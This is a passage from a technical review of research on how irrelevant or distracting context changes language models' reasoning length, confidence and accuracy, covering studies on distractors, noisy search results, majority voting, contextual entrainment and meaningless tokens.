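### Is long reasoning a cause or a symptom?

When a model chooses its own reasoning length, mistakes may cause long responses, rather than the other way around. A model that goes wrong early may notice a contradiction, try to fix it and still give a wrong answer after a long trace. Comparing responses to the same question controls for question difficulty, but it does not rule out this explanation. DeepSeek R1's fall from 70% to 30% is therefore weaker evidence than its size suggests, especially as it did not appear when the researchers requested different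 lengths.

Claude Opus 4's results are stronger evidence, because its accuracy also fell when the researchers requested longer reasoning. But requesting a large reasoning budget may itself suggest that the question is difficult.

The two counting sets also lack a version without distractors, so they do not show how much the distractors lowered accuracy at each reasoning length. Accuracy fell as the number of distractors rose, which suggests that the distractors contributed. On ordinary arithmetic benchmarks, accuracy stayed high as reasoning grew longer.

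All nine models are from 2025, so the results may not apply to newer ones. The researchers also note that most of their tasks are artificial and may not show how often the same failures occur in real use.

### Hard questions with noisy search results

*SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning on factual questions for which a web search returns conflicting or unhelpful pages. Its hardest set has 111 questions, chosen because models including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 failed them on every attempt. The table shows accuracy at three reasoning-effort settings, with the number of correct answers in brackets.

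| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 1.8% (2) | 2.7% (3) | 1.8% (2) |
| o4-mini | 6.3% (7) | 5.4% (6) | 4.5% (5) |
| o3 | 11.7% (13) | 17.1% (19) | 14.4% (16) |

More reasoning effort did not reliably help, but there is no clear evidence in the scores that it did harm. Results for o3-mini and o4-mini differ by only one or two questions across effort levels. The largest change was for o3, which gained six questions from low to medium effort and then lost three at high effort. Pham and colleagues conjecture that longer reasoning amplifies misleading evidence.

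They report similar trends for GPT-5, which they tested after publishing the questions. Its best score, 43.2%, came at high effort, so it did not do worse with the most reasoning than with less.

o3 and o4-mini may also have seen different text at different effort settings, because they ran their own web searches and a model that reasons for longer can search more or choose other pages. Effort could therefore change the evidence as well as how the model handled it. Some of that evidence was false, so the task differs from ignoring irrelevant text.

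Pham and colleagues also tested a wider set of 254 questions, with Google results put directly into the prompt. Accuracy for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, fell from 22.4% to 11.0%, while accuracy for GPT-4.1, which does not reason before answering, fell only from 15.0% to 14.6%. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell about as much when the search results were unhelpful (from 20.9% to 9.1%) as when they conflicted (from 23.6% to 12.5%).

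A model trained to reason is not necessarily better at ignoring bad search results. But another reasoning model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, improved from 4.3% to 11.4% with the same method. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of reasoning length, because the models differ in many other ways.

### The inverse-scaling claim from NoisyBench

The abstract of *Lost in the Noise* states that more test-time computation worsens performance in noisy settings. This claim rests mainly on the similarity test, in which accuracy fell and reasoning grew longer as the added text became more like the question. The test did not vary computation itself, so the similar text could have caused both changes, by misleading the model and by giving it more to examine. If so, making the model stop sooner might not restore its accuracy.

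The longer reasoning does not seem to come from longer inputs, since output length had a weak negative correlation (−0.115) with distractor length. This supports the researchers' view that the models use extra tokens on text that looks useful, but it does not show that those tokens cause the errors.

An appendix to *Lost in the Noise* has a more informative comparison. As in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, the researchers collected five answers per question and sorted them by length, but they did this with and without hard negatives. Without hard negatives, longer answers were less accurate on BBQ and BBEH-Mini, and more accurate on Musique and the TauBench shop tasks. With hard negatives, longer answers were less accurate for every model and benchmark tested.

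The reversal on Musique and TauBench is the clearest sign that misleading text changes the relationship between reasoning length and accuracy. However, the models determined their own reasoning length, so confusion may have made some attempts longer.

### How far do the studies conflict?

| Study | Added text | Task | How reasoning varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Pseudo-words | Benchmark questions | Effort setting or prompt | Steadier answers, with little further gain at high effort |
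| *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* | Numbers or code | Counting two things | Requested length or the model's own | Claude Opus 4 less accurate, o3 mostly stable or better |
| Pham and colleagues | Unhelpful or conflicting search results | Hard factual questions | Effort setting | No reliable gain |
| *Lost in the Noise* | Hard negatives | Questions on documents, logic, bias and tool use | The model's own length | Longer answers less accurate |

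Much of the conflict arises because the studies measured different things. Zhang and colleagues compared answers with and without added text at each effort setting. The others mainly compared shorter with longer reasoning while the text was present. Suppose that longer reasoning lowers accuracy from 99% to 90%, whether or not the prompt contains a distractor. The distractor has no effect at either length, so the model would be perfectly stable by Zhang and colleagues' measure, even though its accuracy fell.

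The added text also differs. Pseudo-words give a model nothing to reason about, so extra steps are likely to go towards the question. When the added text is a probability, a piece of code or a nearly relevant passage, more reasoning gives the model more chances to use it.

Models also had more room to improve on some tasks than on others. On MMLU-Pro, gpt-5.4 gained 6.7 points from low reasoning effort even without pseudo-words. On the counting questions, models were already close to 100% with little or no reasoning, so longer reasoning could lower their accuracy much more than it could raise it.

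The amounts of reasoning may not be comparable either. On MMLU-Pro, gpt-5.4 averaged about 500 reasoning tokens at high effort, while the budgets in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* included 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Models did not always use their full budget, but some of the harm reported in that paper may come from reasoning lengths that gpt-5.4 seldom reached.

These differences occur together, so the studies cannot show which matters most. Accuracy on GSM-IC did not fall with longer reasoning, even though its math problems also contain irrelevant numbers. This suggests that distracting numbers alone are not enough to make longer reasoning harmful. One possible reason is that GSM-IC problems take several steps to solve, so the extra reasoning can help.

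A more decisive experiment would test one model on the same questions with no added text, with pseudo-words and with distractors, at several effort settings, and record the change on each question. The evidence so far supports using at least a little reasoning when a prompt contains unrelated text, but it does not support always choosing the highest setting.

### Sampling several answers and taking a vote

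Another way to use more computation is to ask the model the same question several times and choose the most common answer. Each response can stay short, which avoids the possible harm from very long reasoning. Whether this makes answers steadier depends on how often the model is right in a single response.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives nine independent responses. If each is right with probability p, the vote is right when at least five of them are:

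P(vote is right) = C(9,5)p⁵(1 − p)⁴ + C(9,6)p⁶(1 − p)³ + … + C(9,9)p⁹

C(9,5) is the number of ways to choose five responses out of nine, and so on. In each row of the table, added text makes a single response 15 percentage points less likely to be right.

| One response, without text | One response, with text | Vote, without text | Vote, with text | Loss in the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 100% | 98% | 2 points |
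| 70% | 55% | 90% | 62% | 28 points |
| 60% | 45% | 73% | 38% | 35 points |
| 20% | 5% | 2% | 0% | 2 points |

The vote almost removes the loss in the first row, where the model is still right four times out of five with the added text. It enlarges the loss in the two middle rows, where the text lowers the chance of a correct answer from above one half to near or below it. The loss shrinks in the last row only because the vote is almost always wrong with or without the text. Voting averages out the randomness between responses, but not the effect of the irrelevant text, which is in the prompt for all nine. If that text makes the wrong answer more likely than the right one, adding votes makes a wrong result more likely.

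This is a particular risk for the questions that WTD measures. The worst-affected tenth of Mistral-Large-3's answers on MMLU-Pro lost about 47 points on average. With two possible answers, a drop from 90% to 43% on a question would become a drop from almost 100% to 33% after a vote of nine.

Most MMLU-Pro questions have more than two options, so the correct one can win with less than half of the votes if the wrong answers are spread over several others. But if the added text pushes the model towards one particular wrong answer, the vote works much as it does with two options.

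In the GSM-IC study by Shi and colleagues, accuracy was 22.6 points lower on the altered problems than on the originals when the model generated one solution per problem. A majority vote over 20 solutions raised accuracy on the altered problems to 88.1%. Accuracy on the originals cannot exceed 100%, so the gap with voting was at most 11.9 points, about half its former size.

That model could solve nearly all of the problems in at least one of 20 attempts, so a correct answer was almost always among those being voted on. This is much less common with the hardest SealQA questions. At medium effort, o3-mini answered only 9% of them correctly in at least one of five attempts, and o4-mini answered 16.2%. A majority vote over the same five attempts could not score higher, because the winning answer has to be one the model already gave.

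## How does irrelevant context change the reasoning itself?

Unrelated text often makes a model's reasoning shorter, mainly because the model checks less after finding an answer. Text that looks useful for the question can make the reasoning longer. Most of the evidence for shorter reasoning comes from *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026), which tested five reasoning models on the same problems with and without unrelated material.

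### The same problem in four settings

Each model received a problem in four ways:

- alone, with an instruction to reason step by step
- in the same message as a second, independent problem, which the model also had to solve
- after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, under the label "old data"
- as the second turn of a chat whose first turn was a different problem

The problems came from GPQA Diamond and IMOAnswerBench, a set of 400 Olympiad-level mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of reasoning tokens in brackets. For paired problems, the token count is half the total.

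| Model | Alone | After Shakespeare | After a chat turn | With a second problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPQA Diamond** | | | | |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1% (12,364) | 82.1% (6,939) | 83.8% (4,722) | 83.6% (7,279) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84.1% (3,638) | 82.6% (2,047) | 78.5% (1,353) | 79.8% (2,219) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.3% (10,762) | 57.6% (3,711) | 72.5% (4,476) | 64.0% (7,466) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 89.6% (12,927) | 89.6% (10,922) | 88.7% (3,334) | 89.4% (7,918) |
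| Kimi K2 Thinking | 81.6% (11,121) | 78.0% (7,619) | 73.2% (4,669) | 70.7% (7,635) |
| **IMOAnswerBench** | | | | |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% (28,771) | 67.8% (16,415) | 67.0% (17,404) | 62.4% (20,165) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% (9,240) | 67.0% (6,252) | 71.0% (7,530) | 52.8% (5,635) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% (24,180) | 64.0% (11,876) | 69.3% (19,831) | 64.0% (17,408) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% (23,090) | 80.3% (19,879) | 82.5% (21,693) | 67.0% (13,653) |
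| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% (29,615) | 70.8% (23,380) | 72.8% (30,421) | 65.0% (19,630) |

Models could use up to 80,000 reasoning tokens in every setting, so a lack of space does not explain the shorter traces. Traces grew in only one case, by 3%, when Kimi K2 Thinking answered IMOAnswerBench questions after a chat turn.

The largest cut in reasoning tokens came with almost no loss of accuracy. When the irrelevant context was a chat turn, Gemini 3 Flash Preview used 74% fewer reasoning tokens on GPQA Diamond and its accuracy fell by 0.9 points, which could easily be chance. When the context was Shakespeare, gpt-oss-120b used 66% fewer on the same benchmark, but its accuracy fell by 20.7 points.

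How much a model's reasoning trace shrinks is a poor guide to how much accuracy it loses. On IMOAnswerBench with Shakespeare, models whose traces shrank more always lost more accuracy, from gpt-oss-120b (51% shorter, 9.8 points lost) to Gemini (14% shorter, 2.5 points lost). But on GPQA Diamond after a chat turn, Gemini's traces shrank the most and it lost the least accuracy.

The amount of added text also doesn't reliably predict how much the reasoning shortens. On GPQA Diamond, a chat turn containing one earlier problem and its answer shortened reasoning traces more than 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare did for every model except gpt-oss-120b. Chat histories often leave out the reasoning behind a reply, so the earlier answer may have served as an example of a short solution, but Rodionov and colleagues did not test this.

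Adding more text of the same kind shortens reasoning further. On MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, a few hundred added tokens cut the length of Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning traces by 18%, and longer additions cut it by about half. With the model's reasoning mode off, adding Shakespeare text shortened its responses by only 19%.

The second problem is a special case because the model has to work on it too, so it isn't irrelevant to the whole request. This setting caused the largest losses on IMOAnswerBench, between 9.8 and 19.9 points. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy fell on both problems, to 66.8% on the first and 58.0% on the second.

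Programming tasks gave similar results. On LiveCodeBench, adding Shakespeare text shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning traces by 24%, and its accuracy fell by 2 points. For gpt-oss-120b, the traces were 33% shorter and accuracy fell by 1 point.

### Mathematical lemmas instead of Shakespeare

A model might stop early because a play is an odd thing to find before a mathematics problem. Rodionov and colleagues therefore replaced the plays with lemmas (intermediate results used in proofs) and the lemmas' own proofs.

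Replacing Shakespeare with mathematical lemmas made little difference, though the lemmas shortened reasoning slightly more than the plays did. On IMOAnswerBench, gpt-oss-120b scored 63.5% with 11,055 reasoning tokens when given lemmas, compared with 64.0% and 11,876 tokens when given Shakespeare. Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.0% with 15,465 tokens when given lemmas, compared with 67.8% and 16,415 tokens when given Shakespeare. Rodionov and colleagues do not claim that the lemmas were useful for the problems that followed, so the result does not show what effect a directly helpful lemma would have.

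### Where the cut falls

To see which part of the reasoning disappeared, Rodionov and colleagues found the first point in each trace where the model stated a possible answer. The table shows the average number of tokens before and after that point on MATH-500.

| Model | Before first answer, alone | Before, with Shakespeare | After first answer, alone | After, with Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
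| Qwen3-32B | 797 | 698 | 2,624 | 1,677 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 574 | 516 | 4,115 | 2,029 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 656 | 638 | 1,273 | 589 |

For all three models, at least 90% of the reduction came after the first answer. The models took almost as long as before to reach that answer, then spent much less time on it afterwards.

Rodionov and colleagues also sorted the sentences in Qwen3-32B's traces by function, such as planning, calculating or expressing uncertainty. After a sentence that gave a final answer, the reasoning ended immediately 68% of the time with Shakespeare in the context and 57% of the time without it. The traces seldom mentioned the plays. One included a brief aside about whether a problem came from *Coriolanus*, but dismissed the play as old data and returned to the mathematics. Rodionov and colleagues found no sign that the text had confused the model about its task.

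Skipping checks often does little harm. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) reports that models frequently check earlier results in situations where checking rarely changes them. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) cut reasoning traces short and prompted the model to answer. With only the first 75% of a trace, the model kept over 90% of its originally correct answers and corrected some wrong ones.

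When each trace was cut to its first quarter, just under half of the correct answers stayed correct. Gemini did far better on GPQA Diamond with about a quarter of its usual reasoning, perhaps because it stopped by itself and could finish its solution first, whereas a fixed cut can fall in the middle of a calculation.

The checks seem to matter more on harder problems. Rodionov and colleagues ran Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b 50 times on each of 30 IMOAnswerBench problems, with and without added Shakespeare text. Most of the lost accuracy was on problems that were moderately or very hard for the models without the added text.

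Fewer checks probably don't explain all of gpt-oss-120b's drop in accuracy on GPQA Diamond. With Shakespeare added to the prompt, the model still averaged 3,711 reasoning tokens but scored only 57.6%. In Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, it scored 63.4% on nearly the same questions at low reasoning effort without added text. Low effort averaged 160 reasoning tokens on MMLU-Pro. The prompts differ, but the comparison suggests that the Shakespeare text also made the remaining reasoning less effective.

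### Does the prompt itself end the reasoning?

A trace might end early because of the text in the prompt or because of something the model wrote earlier in the trace. To separate these causes, Rodionov and colleagues took finished traces that Qwen3-32B had written with irrelevant context. They removed the last 64 tokens of each and had the model write 64 new ones, with different amounts of Shakespeare in the prompt. For each trace, the reasoning up to that point was identical, so any systematic difference in the continuations must come from the prompt.

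The table shows how many continuations ended the reasoning, and how many contained words that often introduce a check or a doubt.

| Added text | Reasoning ended | "Wait" | "Alternatively" | "But" | "Maybe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 11% | 17% | 46% | 23% |
| 128 tokens | 26% | 10% | 11% | 38% | 17% |
| 16,000 tokens | 46% | 5% | 5% | 20% | 9% |

In one example, the model works out that 196 has nine divisors and confirms the answer. Without added text, it then starts another check, but with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare added, it gives the answer without checking again.

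Even with the long text, fewer than half of the traces ended within those 64 tokens, although all of them originally had. Whether a trace stops there is therefore partly chance. Traces that took slightly more than 64 tokens to end also counted as unfinished.

Rodionov and colleagues report the same trend in two other models, but not consistently in Gemma 4 31B. When they restarted traces that Gemma had written with Shakespeare in the prompt, 16.1% ended, whether the plays were kept or removed. When a chat turn replaced the plays, 32.9% ended. Shakespeare had shortened Gemma's traces on this benchmark by 36%, so a greater tendency to stop at the last moment cannot explain the shortening in that model.

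### More confidence in identical reasoning

A model may check its answer less when its confidence in that answer is higher. Rodionov and colleagues again removed the last 64 tokens from Qwen3-32B's traces, then inserted a request for the model to rate its confidence in the partial solution, with ten options from "no chance" to "almost certain".

The model chose the top confidence rating more often when the prompt included 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare, although nothing in the plays justified more confidence in the answers. Compared with a prompt that had no added text, the rate rose from 41.2% to 85.4% for traces written with Shakespeare in the prompt, and from 62.0% to 90.4% for traces written without added text.

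These percentages may overstate the change in confidence. The model usually chose between the top two ratings, "highly likely" (80–90%) and "almost certain" (90–100%), so a small rise in confidence could move many traces into the top group. When Rodionov and colleagues asked for a number from 0 to 99 instead, the model mostly chose 98 or 99. For the traces written with Shakespeare, the share of 99s rose only from 82.1% to 90.2%.

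The effect was already present halfway through the reasoning. When the model judged only the first half of those traces, it gave the top rating 16.8% of the time without added text and 36.8% of the time with 16,000 tokens of added text.

Higher confidence may lead the model to stop, but the experiments do not establish this. Rodionov and colleagues changed the prompt and saw both confidence and stopping change. They did not alter confidence while keeping the prompt the same.

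### Can the model be told to keep checking?

Rodionov and colleagues tried two remedies on IMOAnswerBench. In the first, they prompted the model to use the "absolute maximum" reasoning effort and to test its logic against every possible objection. In the second, they took a reasoning trace the model had written with Shakespeare's plays in the prompt, added "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end, and had the model continue with or without the plays.

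The table again shows accuracy and reasoning tokens. In the maximum-effort column, Shakespeare is in the prompt throughout.

| Model | Shakespeare, standard prompt | Maximum-effort prompt | "Wait", Shakespeare kept | "Wait", Shakespeare removed | Problem alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 67.8% (16,415) | 70.5% (15,960) | 68.5% (18,191) | 69.3% (19,865) | 74.5% (28,771) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.0% (6,252) | 70.9% (7,198) | 68.3% (8,058) | 71.8% (10,301) | 72.7% (9,240) |
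| gpt-oss-120b | 64.0% (11,876) | 61.8% (13,494) | Not reported | Not reported | 73.8% (24,180) |

The maximum-effort prompt did not stop irrelevant context from shortening the reasoning traces. It made gpt-oss-120b's traces about 14% longer with and without the Shakespeare plays, so adding the plays still shortened them by 51%. Qwen3.5-27B's traces did not get longer in either setting. The shortening is therefore not just a result of the models interpreting a long prompt as a request for a quick answer, which a clear instruction could correct.

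With Shakespeare as the irrelevant context, accuracy rose by 2.7 points for Qwen and 3.9 for Gemma, and fell by 2.2 for gpt-oss-120b. With 400 problems, changes of this size could be due to chance. Qwen's gain came without any extra reasoning, so if it is real, it would be another sign that reasoning length and accuracy can change separately.

The "Wait" test gives better evidence about cause, because both versions continue the same traces. Removing the Shakespeare text roughly doubled the extra tokens each model wrote, from about 1,800 to 4,000 for Gemma and from about 1,800 to 3,500 for Qwen. So the irrelevant text limits checking even right after an instruction to check.

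Checking with the plays removed recovered 4.8 of the 5.7 points Gemma had lost, so most of its loss may come from errors that a proper check would find. Qwen recovered only 1.5 of 6.7 points, so most of its loss either came from errors already in the trace or needed more checking than one instruction produced. Removing the plays instead of keeping them changed Qwen's score by just 0.8 points, or about three problems.

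Rodionov and colleagues do not report how "Wait" affects traces written without the Shakespeare text. Another round of checking might raise accuracy there too, in which case part of the recovery would not be specific to irrelevant text. Their later fine-tuning experiment kept traces long but did not prevent all of the accuracy loss, which also suggests that restoring length is not enough.

### Other models do not all reason less

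Zhang and colleagues recorded reasoning tokens on MMLU-Pro with and without 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words. The changes were much smaller and not always in the same direction.

| Model and effort | Reasoning tokens, no added text | With pseudo-words | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, low | 160 | 154 | −0.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b, medium | 443 | 405 | +0.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high | 2,041 | 1,631 | −0.4 |
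| gpt-5.4, low | 129 | 119 | −0.6 |
| gpt-5.4, high | 486 | 536 | −0.3 |
| gpt-5.5, low | 130 | 118 | −0.5 |
| gpt-5.5, high | 522 | 516 | −0.5 |

Irrelevant context shortened gpt-oss-120b's reasoning traces, and the reduction grew with effort, from 4% at low to 20% at high. This fits the finding that the model drops checks, because low-effort traces are short and contain few checks to drop. At high effort, gpt-5.5's traces stayed about the same length and gpt-5.4's became 10% longer.

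The much larger cuts in *Reasoning Shift* may reflect its longer added text, its harder problems or its higher effort setting for gpt-oss-120b. Averages can hide changes in length as well as in accuracy.

### Why similar distractors can lengthen reasoning

*Lost in the Noise* suggests that models reason for longer over irrelevant text that resembles the question because they check whether it is relevant. Text from Shakespeare doesn't need this check, and Qwen3-32B usually ignored it or dismissed it in a sentence.

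*OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) found a related effect with multiple-choice questions, where each additional option added about 42 reasoning tokens. The options are part of the question rather than irrelevant context, but the result shows that reasoning can grow when there are more possibilities to rule out.

Text on the same subject as the question evidently doesn't always lengthen reasoning, since the lemmas shortened it. The lemmas were general results, while each hard negative in *Lost in the Noise* matched one question. Text may lengthen reasoning when it seems relevant to the particular question.

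Easily dismissed text also does less harm than numerical distractors when a model reasons for longer. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* repeated its simple counting questions with distractors from unrelated fields, such as a remark that people with little expertise overestimate their ability to count. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect at every reasoning length, whereas numerical distractors had made Claude Opus 4 less accurate the longer it reasoned.

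The two kinds of text may also affect confidence in opposite ways. Qwen3-32B rated its reasoning more highly with Shakespeare in its context. In *Lost in the Noise*, adding up to ten hard negatives steadily raised the entropy of the models' output, a measure of how widely they spread probability over possible next tokens. However, the researchers averaged only the ten highest entropy values in each response. A longer response has more chances to include high values, so some of the increase could come from length alone.

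## Why can text that carries no information change an answer?

A model computes its answer from everything in the prompt, so text that carries no information can still change the answer. Three explanations have some support. A small effect is enough to change an uncertain answer, models are more likely to produce words that are already in the prompt, and added tokens alter the model's internal calculations even when they mean nothing. These explanations are compatible, and nobody appears to have tested all three on the same questions.

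### Uncertain answers are easier to move

The same shift in log odds changes the probability of a correct answer most when that probability is near 50%. A shift of −0.4 lowers a 50% probability by about 10 percentage points, but a 95% probability by only about 2.

Zhang and colleagues' correlation of 0.21 between uncertainty and the size of the change is based on gpt-5.4's answers to all 1,690 questions. Before correction, the correlation was 0.66 for changes in log odds, but much of that came from using the same responses for both measures. For example, if a model that is nearly always right happens to miss four of its 20 attempts without added text, the question looks uncertain, and a normal score with added text looks like a large change. Zhang and colleagues removed this overlap by measuring uncertainty with some of the responses and change with the others.

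Uncertainty did not predict whether an answer would get better or worse. The correlation was close to zero, although it could have been as high as about 0.55 given the noise in the data.

Unclear questions do not explain the changes either. Three other models flagged questions that had several reasonable readings or lacked necessary information, such as one about how far a car travels when it accelerates from rest for an unstated time. All three models flagged 5.3% of the questions, and for 57.9%, no model raised a flag. The number of flags a question received predicted neither the size nor the direction of the change in gpt-5.4's answers. The flags are a rough measure, since no human expert checked them.

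Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the same shift for every question could produce the correlation between uncertainty and change. They estimated this shift at −0.19 and simulated the experiment 200 times. The simulated correlations ranged from −0.02 to +0.04, well below the observed 0.21.

A uniform shift also can't explain the largest drops. A shift of −0.19 lowers accuracy by at most about 5 points, but gpt-5.4's worst-affected questions on MMLU-Pro lost 26.2 points on average, and a drop that large from 50% requires a shift of about −1.15. A uniform negative shift also can't explain why some answers improve, so the shift must differ between questions in both size and direction.

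The simulation does not rule out shifts that vary at random and are unrelated to uncertainty. Twenty responses are too few to detect a change in a nearly certain answer. A fall from 99.9% to 99.7% is the same shift in log odds as a fall from 50% to 25%, but the model would probably get all 20 attempts right before and after. Some of the 0.21 could therefore reflect changes the test could not detect.

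Studies of other disturbances also find that uncertain answers change more. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) reordered the options in multiple-choice questions. When a question whose answer changed was paired with one whose answer did not, the first had the smaller gap between its two leading options in typically 85% of pairs. This held even among questions that the model got wrong in every order, so low accuracy alone does not explain it.

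Answers near a tie can also change even when the prompt stays the same. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) studied a model that judges which of two responses is better. When the researchers ran the same set-up again, the verdict changed on 43.4% of prompts where an independent run had found a tie, but on about 5% of those with the clearest preferences. Correcting for noise therefore matters most when the model is uncertain.

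Answers that look certain can still change. *AMEL* (2026) measured how earlier messages in a conversation bias a model's yes-or-no judgments, and grouped the cases by how much the judgment varied over ten runs without those messages. The average bias score was −0.135 for the most uncertain cases and −0.041 for cases where all ten answers matched. Ten identical answers do not prove certainty, because a model with a 95% chance of saying "yes" will say it ten times in a row about 60% of the time. But the bias in these cases suggests that an answer can change even when "yes" and "no" are not close in probability.

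Uncertainty helps to identify the answers that are likely to move. It does not explain what moves them.

### Models favor words they have already seen

*Llama See, Llama Do* provides one possible source of the push, which it calls contextual entrainment. A token becomes more likely as the next word simply because it has appeared earlier in the prompt. The researchers measured this with logits, the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token before converting them into probabilities:

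change = logit of the token with context − logit of the same token without it

In one test, researchers put the word "Promotion" before a question about the color of a mango's flesh, then measured the logits of "Promotion" and of the correct answer, "orange". They repeated this with true statements on the same topic, true statements on other topics, and false statements. In all five models, words had higher logits when they appeared in the context, even if they were random. Without the context, these words usually had a probability between 0.001% and 0.1%, and adding it could multiply that probability by 10 to 100.

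In four of the five models, random and off-topic context also slightly lowered the logit of the correct answer. False statements had the strongest effect. For a question about Greece, adding "Japan is in Africa" raised "Africa" as an answer more than adding "Japan is in Asia" raised "Asia".

The researchers then looked for the parts of the model responsible. Attention in a language model is split among many units called heads, each of which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads. They used an optimization procedure to search for a small set of heads that, when switched off, would most increase the correct answer's lead over the distracting one. For questions about capital cities, the set contained 36 heads. The table shows the average effect of switching heads off, measured on facts not used in the search.

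| Measure | Heads on, no context | Heads on, with context | Heads off, no context | Heads off, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of correct token | 19.51 | 20.68 | 19.49 | 21.21 |
| Logit of distracting token | 8.75 | 12.99 | 7.87 | 8.01 |
| Average rank of distracting token | 1,757 | 38 | 1,707 | 1,290 |

Context raised the distracting token's logit by 4.24 with the heads on, but by only 0.14 with them off. Switching them off lowered the model's scores by 0.2% to 3% on tests such as translation and spelling correction, so these heads seem to contribute little to those tasks.

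However, copying rarely changed the answer to these questions. The correct capital ranked first on average in all four conditions. Context reduced its lead over the distracting token from 10.76 to 7.69, or from odds of about 47,000 to 1 to about 2,200 to 1. But on questions about the color inside a fruit, the average lead with context was only 0.97, or odds of about 2.6 to 1. Copying is therefore much more likely to produce a wrong answer when the lead is already narrow.

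The search found different heads for different kinds of fact, from 30 for a country's language to 110 for a company's products. If each kind of fact has its own set, switching off the heads would be impractical, because developers would need a new search for each kind. But the sets overlap somewhat, and *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) proposes a "mixed-circuit account" instead of fully separate mechanisms. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found the same tendency for whole sentences in 26 models. They attribute it to 2% to 4% of the heads and report that switching these off reduced the tendency without harming performance.

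### Do larger models copy less?

The effect depends on what the text says and on the size of the model. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured entrainment, a model's tendency to favor words that appear in its context, in seven Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). A false statement raised the logit (the model's raw score) of the wrong answer by 9.69 in the smallest model and 2.30 in the largest. A random word raised its own logit by 0.82 in the smallest model and 1.97 in the largest.

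They describe each trend with a power law:

E(N) = a × N^b

E is the rise in the logit, N is the number of parameters, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. A negative b means that larger models copy less. b was −0.33 for false statements and −0.13 for true ones on the same topic, but +0.09 for unrelated statements and +0.22 for random words. The signs were the same in a second model family, Pythia.

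Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better both at repeating patterns and at rejecting claims that conflict with what they learned in training, and that a random word contains no claim to reject. They did not examine the models' internals, so this remains an interpretation. Liu and Chu found that entrainment falls as models get larger, but they tested sentences rather than random words, so their finding is consistent with these results.

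Even in the largest Cerebras-GPT model, the logit rise of 1.97 makes a random word only about seven times as likely relative to a token whose logit is unchanged. A word that starts with a probability of one in 100,000 would still be very unlikely. These base models are also several years old, and the trend may not extend to current assistants.

### Why copying cannot be the whole cause

Copying best explains changed answers when the added text contains a plausible wrong answer, and pseudo-words contain almost none. If a model favors "nwz" because it recently appeared in the context, that doesn't explain why the model would answer Napoli rather than Liverpool, or compute 11 + 9 as 19. Zhang and colleagues therefore conclude that copying alone does not explain the instability.

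The overlap between pseudo-words and real answers is small but probably not zero, because tokenizers split pseudo-words into short fragments, some of which may also begin real words. A 10,000-token context will contain many such fragments. Zhang and colleagues do not report a test of whether wrong answers begin with fragments from the prompt more often than chance would predict.

Irrelevant text can also make a model favor words that the text does not contain. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) traced irrelevant text through the residual stream, the set of numbers that a model keeps for each token and that every layer adds to. At the positions of irrelevant words, the model's calculations favored other words associated with them. Traces of these associations remained at the position where the model predicts its answer, alongside information that supported the correct one. Ignoring the irrelevant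 words at that point did not remove what they had already contributed. Ordinary text can therefore influence an answer without being copied, but random strings have few associations that could have this effect.

### Meaningless tokens alter the calculation

A more general explanation is that added tokens change the model's internal numbers whatever they mean. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, inserted a row of slashes between the system message and a mathematics question, and report that accuracy improved. They propose the following mechanism:

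1. The attention that a token pays to earlier tokens always adds up to 100%. Each slash takes a small share, which leaves less for the words of the question.
2. The slashes also add a contribution of their own. Because they are identical, they push the result in nearly the same direction each time.
3. The result goes into a feed-forward network, the part of each layer that processes every token separately. There, the push leaves fewer internal values, or activations, close to zero.
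4. Digits, mathematical operators and conjunctions have more near-zero activations than other tokens. Strengthening these may help the model to reason.

The first two steps amount to a simple formula:

new attention output = λ × old attention output + b

Here λ is the share of attention left for the original tokens, and b is what the slashes add. If the slashes take 10% of the attention, λ is 0.9. Shi, Wan and colleagues found this regular pattern in the first layer but not in the second or third. The last step in the list is an assumption, because they measured how many activations were near zero but not whether strengthening those particular tokens caused the better answers.

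The gains were neither large nor universal. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, with the best-performing number of added tokens for each model.

| Model | No added tokens | Slashes | Question marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 63.6% | 66.8% | 58.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 72.4% | 75.0% | 69.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 52.0% | 55.0% | 53.6% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 39.6% | 41.4% | 43.4% |
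| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35.4% | 36.6% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 80.8% | 81.0% | 81.6% |

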